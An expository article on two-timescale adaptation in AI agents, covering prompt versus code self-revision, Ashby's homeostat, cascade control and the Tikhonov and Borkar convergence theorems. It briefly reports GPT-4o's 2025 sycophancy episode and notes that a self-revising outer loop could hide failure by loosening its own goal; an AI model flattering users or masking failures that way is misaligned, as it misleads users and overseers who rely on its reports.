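# Two-Timescale Adaptation: Frequent Cheap Changes and Rare Structural Ones

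## What fast and slow adaptation loops are

In two-timescale adaptation, a system changes itself in response to experience through two processes. The fast process makes frequent, small changes that take few resources, while the slow process makes rare, larger changes that take more resources and alter the conditions under which the fast process works. This approach has a long history in cybernetics, control engineering and applied mathematics. Since 2025, developers of AI agents have used it to decide when an agent should reword its instructions and when it should rewrite its own code.

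### An agent with two loops

One example of an agent is a system that solves arithmetic word problems. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. Training has fixed the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its replies, but two other parts of the agent can be edited without changing them. The prompt, P, is the text that accompanies each problem. It describes the task, gives some advice and sets a rule about the format of the answer. The control logic, C, is ordinary program code that calls the model, finds the answer in its reply, checks it and tries again if the check fails. *PACE* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of agent as a pair, A = (P, C), and keeps the model's weights frozen throughout.

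Suppose the agent works through problems in batches of fifty. After each batch, it compares its answers with the correct ones and revises P. If it often failed to convert minutes into hours, it adds a line to the prompt telling the model to check its units. If the line doesn't help on the next batch, the agent deletes it. This is a feedback loop, a process in which the results of one action become input that shapes the next. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the textbook form, u = K(r − y), from the early literature on control. The correction u grows with the gap between a target r and the measured output y, and the gain K sets how strongly the system reacts to that gap.

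Some errors persist under any wording. For example, the model may make random slips that differ between attempts. A good remedy is to call the model five times on each problem and take the most common answer. Only the code can do that, so the agent has to change C. Such a change costs more to try, because five calls cost about five times as much as one. It is also riskier, because a faulty edit can spoil every answer the agent gives. The agent therefore revises C only occasionally, for instance when several rounds of rewording have not helped.

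The fast loop is the adaptation process that revises P quickly in response to new evidence while the structure stays nearly fixed. The slow loop revises C, which changes the structure within which the fast loop works. A structural change is any change to what the fast loop takes as given.

Whether a component is "structural" depends on its role, which can differ between systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls everything around the model, including control logic, the "scaffold". It treats scaffold edits as faster and easier to reverse than updates to the weights. Control logic is therefore on the fast side of this division, but on the slow side in *PACE*. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for much the same surrounding software and divides it into material that fixed code interprets (instructions,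 stored experience, the order of steps) and the executable machinery itself. A script that only rearranges existing operations belongs to the first category, even though it is code.

Suppose C stays fixed while the agent keeps revising P. After some rounds the revisions stop bringing improvement, and P stays roughly where it is. This end state is the fast loop's settled response to C, written P\*(C). In general notation, with x for the fast variable and y for the slow one, it is x\*(y), the state that x reaches if y stays fixed. Ling and colleagues define P\*(C) as the best possible prompt for a given control logic within a cost budget, but a search with a limited number of attempts may well settle on something worse.

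The value of a structure depends on the settled response. For example, code that takes a vote among five answers may work best with a prompt that encourages varied reasoning. If the old prompt required one fixed method, testing the new code with it would underrate the code. An agent can also overrate a structural change. If the prompt is still half-finished, an elaborate change to the code may produce a gain that one more sentence of advice in the prompt would have achieved with almost no effort.

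Both loops need a reliable measure of improvement. An agent that has seen fifty problems can raise its score on those fifty by writing their answers into the prompt. Developers therefore keep a held-out validation set, a group of problems with known answers that are used only to test revisions. The set becomes less reliable with use, because every test result that guides the next revision reveals a little information about the set. Wei and colleagues derive a statistical guarantee for accepting revisions that holds only if each round of candidates is tested on fresh, independent validation data.

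The agent in this example never changes its weights. Other agents do, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In these systems, the weights can be the slow variable and the prompt the fast one.

### Ashby's ultrastable system

W. Ross Ashby gave the clearest early account of two such loops in *Design for a Brain* (1952; second edition 1960). Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He wanted to know how a brain, considered as a machine with no purposes of its own, could come to behave adaptively. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) sets out Ashby's argument, which starts from what he called essential variables.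 These are quantities closely linked to survival, such as body temperature or blood sugar. Behaviour is adaptive if it helps keep them within viable limits.

An ultrastable system does this with two feedbacks. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces the definition from the 1960 edition, in which an organism's "reacting part" and its environment interact continuously. This fast loop constantly makes small corrections. The second feedback works "intermittently and at a much slower order of speed". It acts on what Ashby called step-mechanisms, parts that hold one value for a while and then jump to another. They jump when, and only when, the essential variables leave their limits. The values of the step-mechanisms determine how the reacting part responds to the environment.

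Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to test the reasoning, and finished it in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's angle controlled the electric current its unit sent to the other three, and the currents a unit received pushed its own magnet. If the connections were suitable, the magnets returned to the centre after being pushed aside. Otherwise, each movement reinforced the next, and the magnets moved away from the centre at increasing speed.

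The strength and direction of the connections depended on four stepping switches, one for each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, giving 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the electrical values at those positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch moved to its next position. The switch kept stepping at regular intervals until it reached a setting that brought the magnet back. The machine had no information about which settings would work, so it could only try them in turn.

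In one recorded trial, with a single unit connected to itself, the operator reversed a connection by hand. The unit became unstable, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to be stable. After another reversal, the switch stepped through three positions that failed before reaching one that worked. In another trial, the operator joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together, which nobody had anticipated when Ashby built the machine. The system became unstable, searched, and found settings that worked. When the operator removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the slow loop had fitted the connections to conditions that included the fibre.

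Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An autopilot wired backwards to the ailerons, the wing flaps that control roll, makes every roll worse and never corrects the fault. A homeostat wired the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but when the deviation reached the limit, it would change its own connections until the plane levelled out.

This assumes that the plane survives the search. In a related objection, Di Paolo asks how a truly essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the organism. Ashby's answer was to set the limit that triggers a change well inside the limit that kills, which leaves room for an unspecified number of failed trials. If one setting in ten is stable, a blind search needs about ten trials on average, and an organism or an aircraft may not survive that many.

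Ashby's reason for having two loops, in Di Paolo's account, is that many organisms face two sorts of disturbance: frequent small pushes to their variables, and occasional lasting changes to the parameters that govern them. In an aircraft, a gust of wind is the first sort and a reversed aileron connection is the second. A system that rearranged its structure after every gust would keep discarding good arrangements. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), which reads the homeostat as a machine with two clocks, similarly argues that if the homeostat's relay stepped in proportion to every small error, the system would switch back and forth between configurations.

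The homeostat's slow loop changed the machine's connections, but the way it changed them was fixed. For this reason, Ren and colleagues place Ashby among the forerunners of self-improving systems but do not count machines of that period as self-improving in the full sense.

### Inner and outer loops in engineering

Control engineers use a related arrangement called cascade control. Suppose a plant heats a tank with steam. A temperature controller could work the steam valve directly, but if the supply pressure dropped, the controller wouldn't respond until the tank had cooled. Engineers therefore also measure the steam flow and add a second controller that holds the flow at a target. This flow controller is the inner loop, and the temperature controller is the outer loop, which now only sets the target. *Other control strategies*, from the Indian engineering course series NPTEL, explains that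 the extra measurement shows a disturbance sooner than the main variable does.

In the university lecture notes *Cascade Control*, Schmidt requires the inner loop to be considerably faster than the outer one. According to the NPTEL course, cascade control brings little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster. In the course's procedure, the engineer tunes and closes the inner loop first, then designs the outer loop around the inner loop's behavior. This is similar to the agent that finishes with its prompt before it judges its code. However, the outer loop of a cascade does much less than Ashby's switches, because it only changes one number supplied to the inner loop and leaves the wiring the same.

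### The mathematics of two speeds

The mathematics of such systems goes back to the Russian mathematician A. N. Tikhonov. Tikhonov (1948), in *On the dependence of the solutions of differential equations*, studied the effect of a small parameter on the solutions of such equations, and Tikhonov (1952), in *Systems of differential equations containing small parameters in the derivatives*, took up the case that matters for two loops. In its simplest form there are two equations:

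ε dx/dt = g(x, y)

dy/dt = f(x, y)

The timescale ratio ε is the speed of the slow loop divided by the speed of the fast one, so when ε is small, x changes about 1/ε times as fast as y. If g = y − x, then x always moves towards y, and the settled response is x\*(y) = y. With ε = 0.01, x closes most of any gap within a few hundredths of a unit of time, while a y changing at an ordinary rate moves only a few per cent. To a good approximation, one can therefore replace x by x\*(y) and study the slow equation alone.

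Tikhonov's equations contain no noise, but an agent learns from noisy results. Stochastic approximation is a family of methods for finding where an unknown function equals zero when every measurement contains random error. The basic method, by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, takes a small step after each measurement and shortens the steps over time, so that the errors average out. Karmakar (2020), in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*, gives a reason to run two such processes together. Many algorithms call a subroutine at every step, and the subroutine is often a long search of its own. The traditional approach runs that search almost to its end before each step of the main algorithm. The alternative is to run both at once and shrink the main algorithm's steps faster, so that the inner search has always nearly solved its problem for the main algorithm's current values.

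Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed this scheme by relating it to differential equations of Tikhonov's type, and gave conditions under which both processes converge. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, credits Borkar with the algorithm and gives a new analysis using martingales, a tool from probability theory. The slow variable in Borkar's scheme moves by a very small amount at every step, whereas the switches in Ashby's homeostat stood still for long periods and then jumped. An agent that occasionally rewrites its code behaves like the switches.

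### The idea in language-model agents

Two papers from May 2026 apply the idea to language-model agents. *PACE*, by Ling and colleagues, reports that some existing agents revised only their prompts, while others could rewrite their own code at any point. It puts these changes on separate schedules: the agent rewords its prompt until the gains run out, and only then tries an edit to its control logic, which has to pass a held-out test. Wang and colleagues draw directly on Ashby. They propose an inner loop that holds a long-running agent to its goal, for example by repeating the original instructions at intervals, and an outer loop that revises the goal if the agent still keeps drifting away from it. This departs from Ashby's homeostat, whose limits stayed fixed while its connections changed. An outer loop that can change the limits can also hide a failure by loosening the goal, so it matters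 that Wang and colleagues include referral to a human overseer among its possible responses. Borkar's guarantee does not extend to either design, because prompts and programs are not quantities that move by ever smaller steps. Ling and colleagues present *PACE* as a way of scheduling changes and do not claim that it finds the best P and C together.

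## Speed, frequency, cost and reversibility

The arithmetic agent's prompt edits take effect quickly, happen often, cost little and are easy to undo, while its code edits are the opposite in all four respects. These four properties are separate, though people who write about two timescales often treat them as one. In several published systems, the same loop is fast by one measure and slow by another.

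### The four properties

Speed is how soon a change alters behaviour after the decision to make it. For a variable that moves gradually, speed is its rate of movement, and the timescale ratio ε compares these rates. In April 2025, an update to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, late on a Sunday night to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours.

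Frequency is the number of changes a system commits per unit of time or per task. Trials should be counted separately, because an agent may test twenty prompts and keep one.

Cost covers the resources needed to make and test a change. A change can also increase the resources used by every later task. In experiments by Ling and colleagues, evolved prompts typically raised the number of tokens (units of text) used per question to 1.1 or 1.2 times the baseline. The code the agent arrived at for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, raised it to about 3.6 times the baseline.

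Reversibility is harder to define. *POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A prompt edit easily meets the first two if the developer keeps old versions, but once the agent has answered a customer under the new prompt, some effects of the edit cannot be undone.

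*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by how far they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be reversed exactly by deleting it. Sending an email can't be reversed, but the agent can compensate by sending a correction. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The agent's own context is only data, so the agent can always cut it back to an earlier point.

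### Systems in which the properties diverge

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) train language models with a method they call Fast-Slow Training. The slow part is the model's weights, which are adjusted by reinforcement learning. The fast part is a set of four or eight prompts, which an optimiser called GEPA revises using a second model's criticism of the first one's attempts. In each cycle, GEPA produces new prompts for the current weights, and the weights are then updated six times while the prompts stay fixed, so the slow weights change more often than the fast prompts.

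A prompt revision also takes more compute than a weight update. On CodeIO, a task of predicting a program's output, each weight update uses 256 rollouts, or attempts by the model at a problem. GEPA adds an average of 116 rollouts per weight update, or about 696 per revision, since it revises the prompt once every six updates. Training the weights alone takes 163 seconds per step and Fast-Slow Training takes 329, so a six-step cycle takes about 1,000 seconds longer. Most of that extra time presumably goes to the prompt revision.

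Tiwari and colleagues call the weights slow because updating them takes a lot of compute and they store behaviour that persists across tasks. They call text fast because it can be changed often and with little compute, and takes effect immediately. The points about persistence and immediate effect hold in their own schedule, but those about compute and frequency hold only when comparing equal changes in behaviour, since one new prompt can redirect the model while one weight update moves it slightly. The slow variable in Borkar's scheme is slow in the same sense.

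A fast variable and a slow one can update equally often. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) predicts a robot's movements and corrects the predictions with a fast state and a slow state. Both states update at every observed step, from the same prediction error. The fast state is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so about half of any correction is gone after three steps. The slow state has no such decay. A knock to the robot's arm mainly changes the fast state, so its effect fades. If the arm picks up a heavy load, the error recurs at every step and accumulates in the slow state.

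The two states differ in persistence, which is how long a change lasts if nothing removes it. Even the more persistent changes are reversible, because the system resets both states to zero before each new stretch of observations.

Changes to weights can also be easy to undo. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report that developers increasingly put changes into small, reversible modules instead of the main weights. One such module is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. Removing the adapter, or loading an earlier copy of it, restores the earlier model exactly.

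Suppose an agent tries a new line in its prompt for one afternoon and, during that time, emails a customer to promise a refund. The developer can delete the line in seconds, but the customer still has the email. Whether an adaptation can be reversed depends on what the agent did while using it, as well as on where the change was stored.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) stores both levels as text files in the same format. The task skill is a set of written procedures for the task. The meta-skill is five more files that govern how the system improves the task skill: how it diagnoses a failure, which earlier attempts it consults, how many revisions it tries, what it proposes and how it writes the edit to disk. One pipeline, running on one frozen model, rewrites both levels and saves snapshots of both. The task skill changes at every iteration, but the meta-skill changes,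 by default, at every second one. Each task-skill edit responds to a single failed example, and a meta-skill that changed as often would react to the same noise. Although both levels are stored and edited in the same way, a change to the meta-skill is structural because it alters how the system improves the task skill.

### Where authors draw the line

*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of self-improvement, each more permanent and requiring more computation than the one before. At the lowest level, the agent writes a lesson after a failure, such as the correct date format for some service, and retrieves it when a similar task comes up. At the middle level, training on the agent's own successful attempts moves their reasoning into the weights. At the highest level, reinforcement learning searches for strategies that the recorded attempts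 may not contain.

This ordering does not depend on frequency. In the deployment that Cao and colleagues envisage, the most expensive level runs continuously so that the agent keeps up with changes in business rules and software. "Permanence" is also ambiguous, because a stored lesson lasts until someone deletes it and a trained model lasts until someone reloads the old one. The two differ more clearly in how precisely a developer can undo them. A developer can delete a single lesson from memory, but a lesson in the weights is not stored separately. The simplest way to remove it is to return to an earlier checkpoint, which also discards everything the model has learned since.

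Nguyen and colleagues separate a humanoid robot's actions from changes to the robot itself. They describe the robot by its policy (the rule that selects its actions), perception, memory, workflow and body. In their fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while all five stay fixed. In their slow loop, which takes hours to months, an update rule uses the robot's experience to change them. The fast loop is therefore not adaptation in the sense used here, and all three of Auton's levels, including the stored lesson, would belong to the slow loop. The two speeds of adaptation in this scheme are the slow loop and a still slower "meta-update", which adjusts the update rule's own parameters.

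### The argument for the principle

Speed, cost and reversibility are properties of a change, while frequency is a choice about how often to make it. The two-timescale principle is to make cheap, reversible changes often and structural changes rarely, once the cheap ones have stopped helping.

One premise of two-timescale adaptation is that an agent can try more changes when each takes fewer model calls to test. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1,000 model calls. Testing a prompt on 50 problems takes 50 calls, so the agent can test 20 prompts. Testing code that calls the model five times per problem takes 250 calls, so the agent can test only four versions. If each trial has a one-in-ten chance of finding an improvement, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 for the prompts and 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34 for the code.

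This calculation assumes that trials of new wording and new code are equally likely to bring an improvement, which may not stay true. A better measure is the expected gain per call, pg/c, where p is the probability of an improvement, g is its size and c is the number of calls the trial uses. When better wording can't fix anything more, p is close to zero for prompts, so four trials of new code are worth more than twenty of new wording.

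A change that is easy to write may be expensive to test. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep replies short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After the release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to that prompt. Running the suite costs about as much for one sentence as for a new module.

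A second premise is that the loss from a reversible error is bounded. If a bad change does harm at a rate h, goes unnoticed for a time T, and undoing it adds a loss of r, the total loss is hT + r. This is bounded only if h and T are limited and undoing the change stops the harm. A change that is easy to make and reverse can therefore do a great deal of damage if it reaches many people before anyone notices. Anthropic removed its line after four days, but users had already received the poorer code. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o only after the sycophantic version had validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions for several days.

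Zhai and colleagues work out the cost that remains when an agent's past action conflicts with what its user now wants. If the action has an exact inverse, the only cost is running that inverse. If the agent can only compensate for the action, some cost is unavoidable, whatever algorithm it uses. If it can do neither, it can't fully satisfy the new request. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, so their practical importance depends on how many actions lack an exact inverse.

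In a draft registry, Waghmare and Sufi classify 536 tools that agents can call. They put 333 in the lowest class, for read-only tools, and 115 of the other 203 in the highest class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. The labels are uncertain because when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the resulting 148 ratings matched the registry.

Undoing a change can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased work that someone else had added later. When two parts of an agent have adapted to each other, reverting only one can also lower performance. When Tiwari and colleagues paired their trained weights with a prompt optimised for the original model, accuracy on a fact-checking task was 17.9%, compared with 21.2% for the prompt that had evolved alongside the weights. Many agents also have no way to undo a change. *Always-On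 Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

The principle also assumes that structural changes are harder to evaluate. Ling and colleagues describe a small model that rewrote a correct solver to add verification but left out essential context from the task. The new code ran without errors, and accuracy clearly fell. An improvement procedure is harder still to evaluate, because it produces no answers to score. In *MetaSkill-Evolve*, Wang and colleagues score a meta-skill m by the average gain from the revisions it leads to:

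P(m | s) = E[(1/K) Σₖ (U(s′ₖ) − U(s))]

Here U is the expected score on the task, s is the current task skill, and s′₁ to s′ₖ are its K revisions. The system estimates U from a limited set of validation problems, so every term is a difference between two noisy scores, and a reliable estimate needs many runs. For a related reason, Nguyen and colleagues include a penalty in their robot's objective for changing the policy or body faster than anyone can verify the changes.

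For ordinary code, though, the premise is weaker. A few fixed examples are often enough to check a parser, the code that extracts an answer from a reply, but they can't cover the effects of a sentence in a prompt, which can change every reply. Anthropic's line got through weeks of testing, and Ling and colleagues found that prompt edits alone can make an agent less reliable. Changes are hard to evaluate when their effects are indirect and widespread, which is common for structural changes but also happens with other kinds.

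Finally, the principle assumes that a structure is best judged after the fast loop has adapted to it, because an old prompt can make good new code look bad. This takes a lot of computation, since the agent would have to re-tune its prompt for every candidate, including those it rejects. *PACE* does this only in part. Its stated objective scores control logic C with the best prompt for it, P\*(C), but the agent re-tunes its prompt only after new code has passed the acceptance test. There may also be no single best-adapted prompt to use for judging the code, if the prompt that the agent reaches depends on its earlier changes (hysteresis).

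Waiting for the fast loop before changing the structure does the most harm when the structure is what limits performance. If a parser discards a third of all correct answers, however they are worded, no prompt can bring the score above two thirds. Until someone repairs the parser, each round of prompt revision can deliver only part of its benefit. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier robot model on similar grounds. Its slow variable updates only at fixed intervals, so after a sudden change it reflects the old conditions until the next update.

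Ling and colleagues varied when *PACE* may start editing its code. On MMLU, an agent that never edited its code scored 83.2%, one that could edit it after the first round of prompt revision scored 88.4%, and one that waited until revising prompts had nearly stopped improving results scored 88.9%. Waiting added only half a point. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the corresponding scores were 71.8%, 72.5% and 76.1%, so starting early lost most of the benefit of editing the code.

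### Related ideas

Several better-known methods also couple two processes, and one system can be an example of more than one of them.

Alternating optimisation improves one group of variables while holding another fixed, then does the reverse, with the same objective throughout. It differs from two-timescale adaptation in that swapping the two groups changes only which goes first. In *PACE*, swapping them would mean rewriting the code until the gains ran out and only then revising the prompt, which is the opposite of the two-timescale principle. Fast-Slow Training is close to alternating optimisation because it updates its weights and prompts in turn to increase the same reward.

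In bilevel optimisation, an outer choice depends on the solution to an inner problem: maximise F(x\*(y), y), where x\*(y) is the x that maximises G(x, y). A bilevel problem can be defined without any reference to timing, which is the defining feature of a two-timescale method. The objective that Ling and colleagues give for control logic has this nested form, but both levels maximise the same utility, so choosing the best C with the best P for each C gives the same optimum as choosing both together. The nesting affects how the agent searches, but not which answer is best. If F and G differ, it can affect the answer as well.

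In meta-learning, an outer process improves the way an inner process learns. A slow loop meets this description if it can select a structure that performs worse now but helps the fast loop improve more quickly. *MetaSkill-Evolve* can do this because it credits a meta-skill with the gains it produces. *PACE* would reject such a structure, since it accepts new code only if that code immediately scores higher than the old code.

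In hierarchical control, an upper layer sends targets or commands to a lower one while the system runs. To distinguish this from two-timescale adaptation, we can ask whether the upper layer would still have work to do if no lasting changes to the system were allowed. The temperature controller on a steam-heated tank would keep setting targets for the flow controller. The slow loop that Nguyen and colleagues describe would stop, although their robot could still walk and pick things up.

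## Why a slow loop can treat a fast one as settled

A slow loop should judge a structure by the fast loop's settled response, x\*(y). But a fast loop that learns from noisy results never fully settles, and waiting for it to get close takes time. Borkar's 1997 theorem gives conditions under which the slow loop can instead respond at every step to the fast loop's current state, and both loops still converge to the values they would have reached if it had waited.

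### One noisy process

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered experiments whose average result depends on a setting that the experimenter chooses. Suppose a pharmacologist wants to find the dose to which half of all animals respond. Each animal either responds or doesn't, so a single result reveals little. Robbins and Monro's rule is to test one animal, adjust the dose slightly and test the next:

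x(k+1) = x(k) + a(k)[½ − r(k)]

Here x(k) is the dose for animal number k, r(k) is 1 if the animal responds and 0 if it doesn't, and a(k) is the step size. The dose falls by a(k)/2 if the animal responds and rises by a(k)/2 if it doesn't. More than half of the animals respond to doses above the target, and fewer than half to doses below it, so the dose moves toward the target on average.

The steps have to shrink, but not too quickly. If a(k) stayed at 1, the dose would keep jumping by half a unit even after it had reached the right value. If a(k) halved each time (1, ½, ¼ and so on), its values would add up to 2 and the dose could move at most one unit from where it began, so a dose that started three units too low would never reach the target.

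Two conditions exclude these failures, where Σ stands for the sum over all steps:

Σ a(k) = ∞ and Σ a(k)² < ∞

The infinite sum means that the process can travel any distance. The finite sum of squares limits the effect of noise. The step size scales an error with variance σ² down to one with variance a(k)²σ², and if the errors are uncorrelated, these variances add up to at most σ² Σ a(k)². Since that total is finite, the errors after step k matter less and less as k grows. The choice a(k) = 1/k meets both conditions, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit while the squares add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. With these step sizes, a process that estimates an average by moving towards each new measurement computes the running mean.

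Robbins and Monro's proof follows the mean squared distance from the target, D(k). Each step changes it by

D(k+1) − D(k) = a(k)²e(k) − 2a(k)d(k)

where e(k) is the mean squared size of the correction before scaling, and d(k), which is never negative, measures the average pull towards the target. The e terms can add only a finite amount in total. D(k) can't fall below zero, so the d terms must have a finite total as well, and D(k) must approach some limit. If that limit were above zero, the pull would stay strong enough for its total, weighted by the step sizes, to be infinite. The limit is therefore zero. Karmakar notes that J. R. Blum later strengthened the result to convergence with probability 1, which means that the runs that fail to converge have a total probability of zero.

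### Two coupled processes

The two-timescale scheme runs two processes of this kind, each of which depends on the current value of the other:

x(k+1) = x(k) + a(k)[h(x(k), y(k)) + noise]

y(k+1) = y(k) + b(k)[g(x(k), y(k)) + noise]

Here h is the average direction of the fast variable and g is that of the slow one. Both step-size sequences meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, and the ratio b(k)/a(k) tends to zero.

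The alternative is the nested procedure, which runs x until it is close to x\*(y) before each update of y. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, consider this sound if x converges whenever y is held fixed. But the runs have to keep getting longer, because y can converge to its target only if the errors in x keep shrinking.

How small the ratio must be depends on h and g, which the user typically doesn't know. Konda and Tsitsiklis call a ratio that tends to zero a "safe choice", since it will eventually fall below whatever threshold applies.

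Take a(k) = k^−0.6 and b(k) = k^−0.9. Both sums are infinite because neither exponent is beyond −1, and the sums of squares are finite because squaring doubles the exponents to −1.2 and −1.8. The ratio is k^−0.3, which falls slowly:

| Step k | a(k) | b(k) | b(k)/a(k) | Total of a so far | Total of b so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0020 | 0.13 | 38 | 11 |
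| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0000040 | 0.016 | 626 | 30 |

Each total measures how much time has passed for its loop. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the fast loop's total grows by 588 and the slow loop's by only 20.

### The idea of the proof

The usual proof replaces the noisy recursions with differential equations, a method that Karmakar credits to Lennart Ljung. Computers commonly solve dx/dt = h(x) by taking many short steps, each in the direction h(x). A stochastic approximation does the same with noise added. As the step sizes shrink, its path approaches a solution of the equation, and the noise within any fixed stretch of clock time averages out.

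We first measure time on the fast clock. In one unit of this time, y moves by an amount proportional to b(k)/a(k), which tends to zero. Over any fixed stretch of fast time, y is therefore almost constant, and x nearly follows dx/dt = h(x, y) with y frozen. If x\*(y) is a stable resting point of that equation, x approaches it. This point moves as y drifts, but ever more slowly on the fast clock, so the gap between x(k) and x\*(y(k)) shrinks to zero.

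Now measure time on the slow clock. At step 1,000, one unit of slow time contains about 8 units of fast time, and at step 1,000,000 it contains about 63. The fast variable therefore has longer and longer to settle before y has moved appreciably. One can replace x with x\*(y) in the slow equation and make an error that tends to zero:

dy/dt = g(x\*(y), y)

This is the reduced equation. If all its solutions approach a single point y\*, then y(k) converges to y\*, and x(k) converges to x\*(y\*).

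Stability depends on the reduced equation, not on the slow process taken alone, as a small example shows. Let h = 2y − x and g = 1 + y − x. With x held still, y is unstable, because a larger y grows faster. But x settles to x\*(y) = 2y, and substituting this into g gives dy/dt = 1 − y, so y converges to 1 and x to 2. A fast enough x therefore stabilises y. If both moved at the same speed without noise, the pair would circle the point (2, 1) forever. If y were the fast variable, it would diverge before x could respond.

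### What the theorem assumes

Borkar restates the theorem in a later paper on more general cases. Besides the conditions on the step sizes, it needs the following:

- The functions h and g are Lipschitz, which means that their values change by at most some fixed multiple of any change in x and y.
- For every fixed y, the fast equation has one resting point x\*(y), which attracts x from any starting value, and x\*(y) is itself a Lipschitz function of y.
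- The reduced equation has one resting point y\*, which attracts y from any starting value.
- The noise averages zero at every step, whatever has happened before, and its variance grows no faster than the squared size of x and y.
- Both x and y stay bounded with probability 1.

Under these assumptions, x(k) and y(k) converge to x\*(y\*) and y\* with probability 1.

Under the Lipschitz conditions, a small error in x causes only a small error in the direction y moves, and a small step in y shifts the settled response x\*(y) only slightly. If x\*(y) instead jumped from 0 to 100 as y passed some threshold, a tiny step across that threshold would leave x 100 units from its target. For a while, y would then respond to an x that was far from settled.

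When h and g are linear, Konda and Tsitsiklis reduce the stability assumptions to conditions on the eigenvalues of two matrices, one for the fast equation and one for the reduced equation. In the example above, each matrix is a single number, the slope of its equation. Both slopes are −1, and a negative slope means that deviations shrink, so both assumptions hold. In the linear case with independent noise of constant variance, boundedness needs no separate assumption.

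### Tikhonov's theorem

Tikhonov's theorem is the noise-free counterpart. It concerns the equations introduced earlier, which in the present notation are ε dx/dt = h(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y). If we set ε to zero to study small ε, the first differential equation becomes the algebraic condition h(x, y) = 0, as the lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* explain. The starting value of x usually doesn't satisfy this condition.

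*On Tykhonov's theorem for convergence of solutions of slow and fast systems* (Lobry, Sari and Touhami, 1998) describes how the solution behaves given this mismatch. At first, x moves rapidly to x\*(y) while y stays near its starting value, a phase called the boundary layer. After that, y follows the reduced equation and x stays close to x\*(y). As ε tends to zero, over any fixed period, the true path of y approaches the solution of the reduced equation, and the path of x approaches x\*(y) except at the very start.

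In the earlier example with ε = 0.01, suppose x starts at 3 and y at 0. Within 0.05 units of time, x falls nearly to zero, its settled response for y = 0, while y moves by only about 0.02. Then y rises towards 1 and x towards 2. After one unit of time, the true value of y is 0.63, which matches the solution of the reduced equation to two decimals.

The assumptions resemble Borkar's, but they are local. The resting point x\*(y) only has to attract x from nearby, and x has to start close enough to be attracted. Lobry and colleagues point out that this distance can shrink to zero as y varies, even if every x\*(y) in a closed and bounded range attracts its surroundings. Tikhonov believed that a single distance would work for all of them. Later versions of the theorem therefore assume a common minimum distance. Without one, y could drift to a value where x\*(y) no longer attracts x from its current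 position.

Tikhonov's original result covers a finite period. Lobry and colleagues extend the approximation to all later times if the reduced equation has a stable resting point and y starts at a value that leads to it. The small error from using x\*(y) then does not build up, because the reduced equation keeps pulling y towards that point.

Tikhonov's ε is constant during a run, and his theorem covers what happens across runs as ε gets smaller, whereas in Borkar's scheme the ratio b(k)/a(k) shrinks within a single run. For a system with a fixed ratio, Tikhonov's theorem guarantees only a good approximation once that ratio is small enough.

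### Actor-critic learning

The standard application in machine learning is actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning. The actor is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation under that policy. After each action, the critic compares its estimate with what happened and corrects it. The actor then makes the action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if worse.

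The critic's target depends on the actor's policy. Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions. The value of turning left at the first depends on which way the robot tends to go at the second, so changing the policy at the second junction makes the critic's old estimates wrong. In the theorem's notation, the critic's parameters are x, the actor's are y, and x\*(y) is the critic's best set of estimates for policy y.

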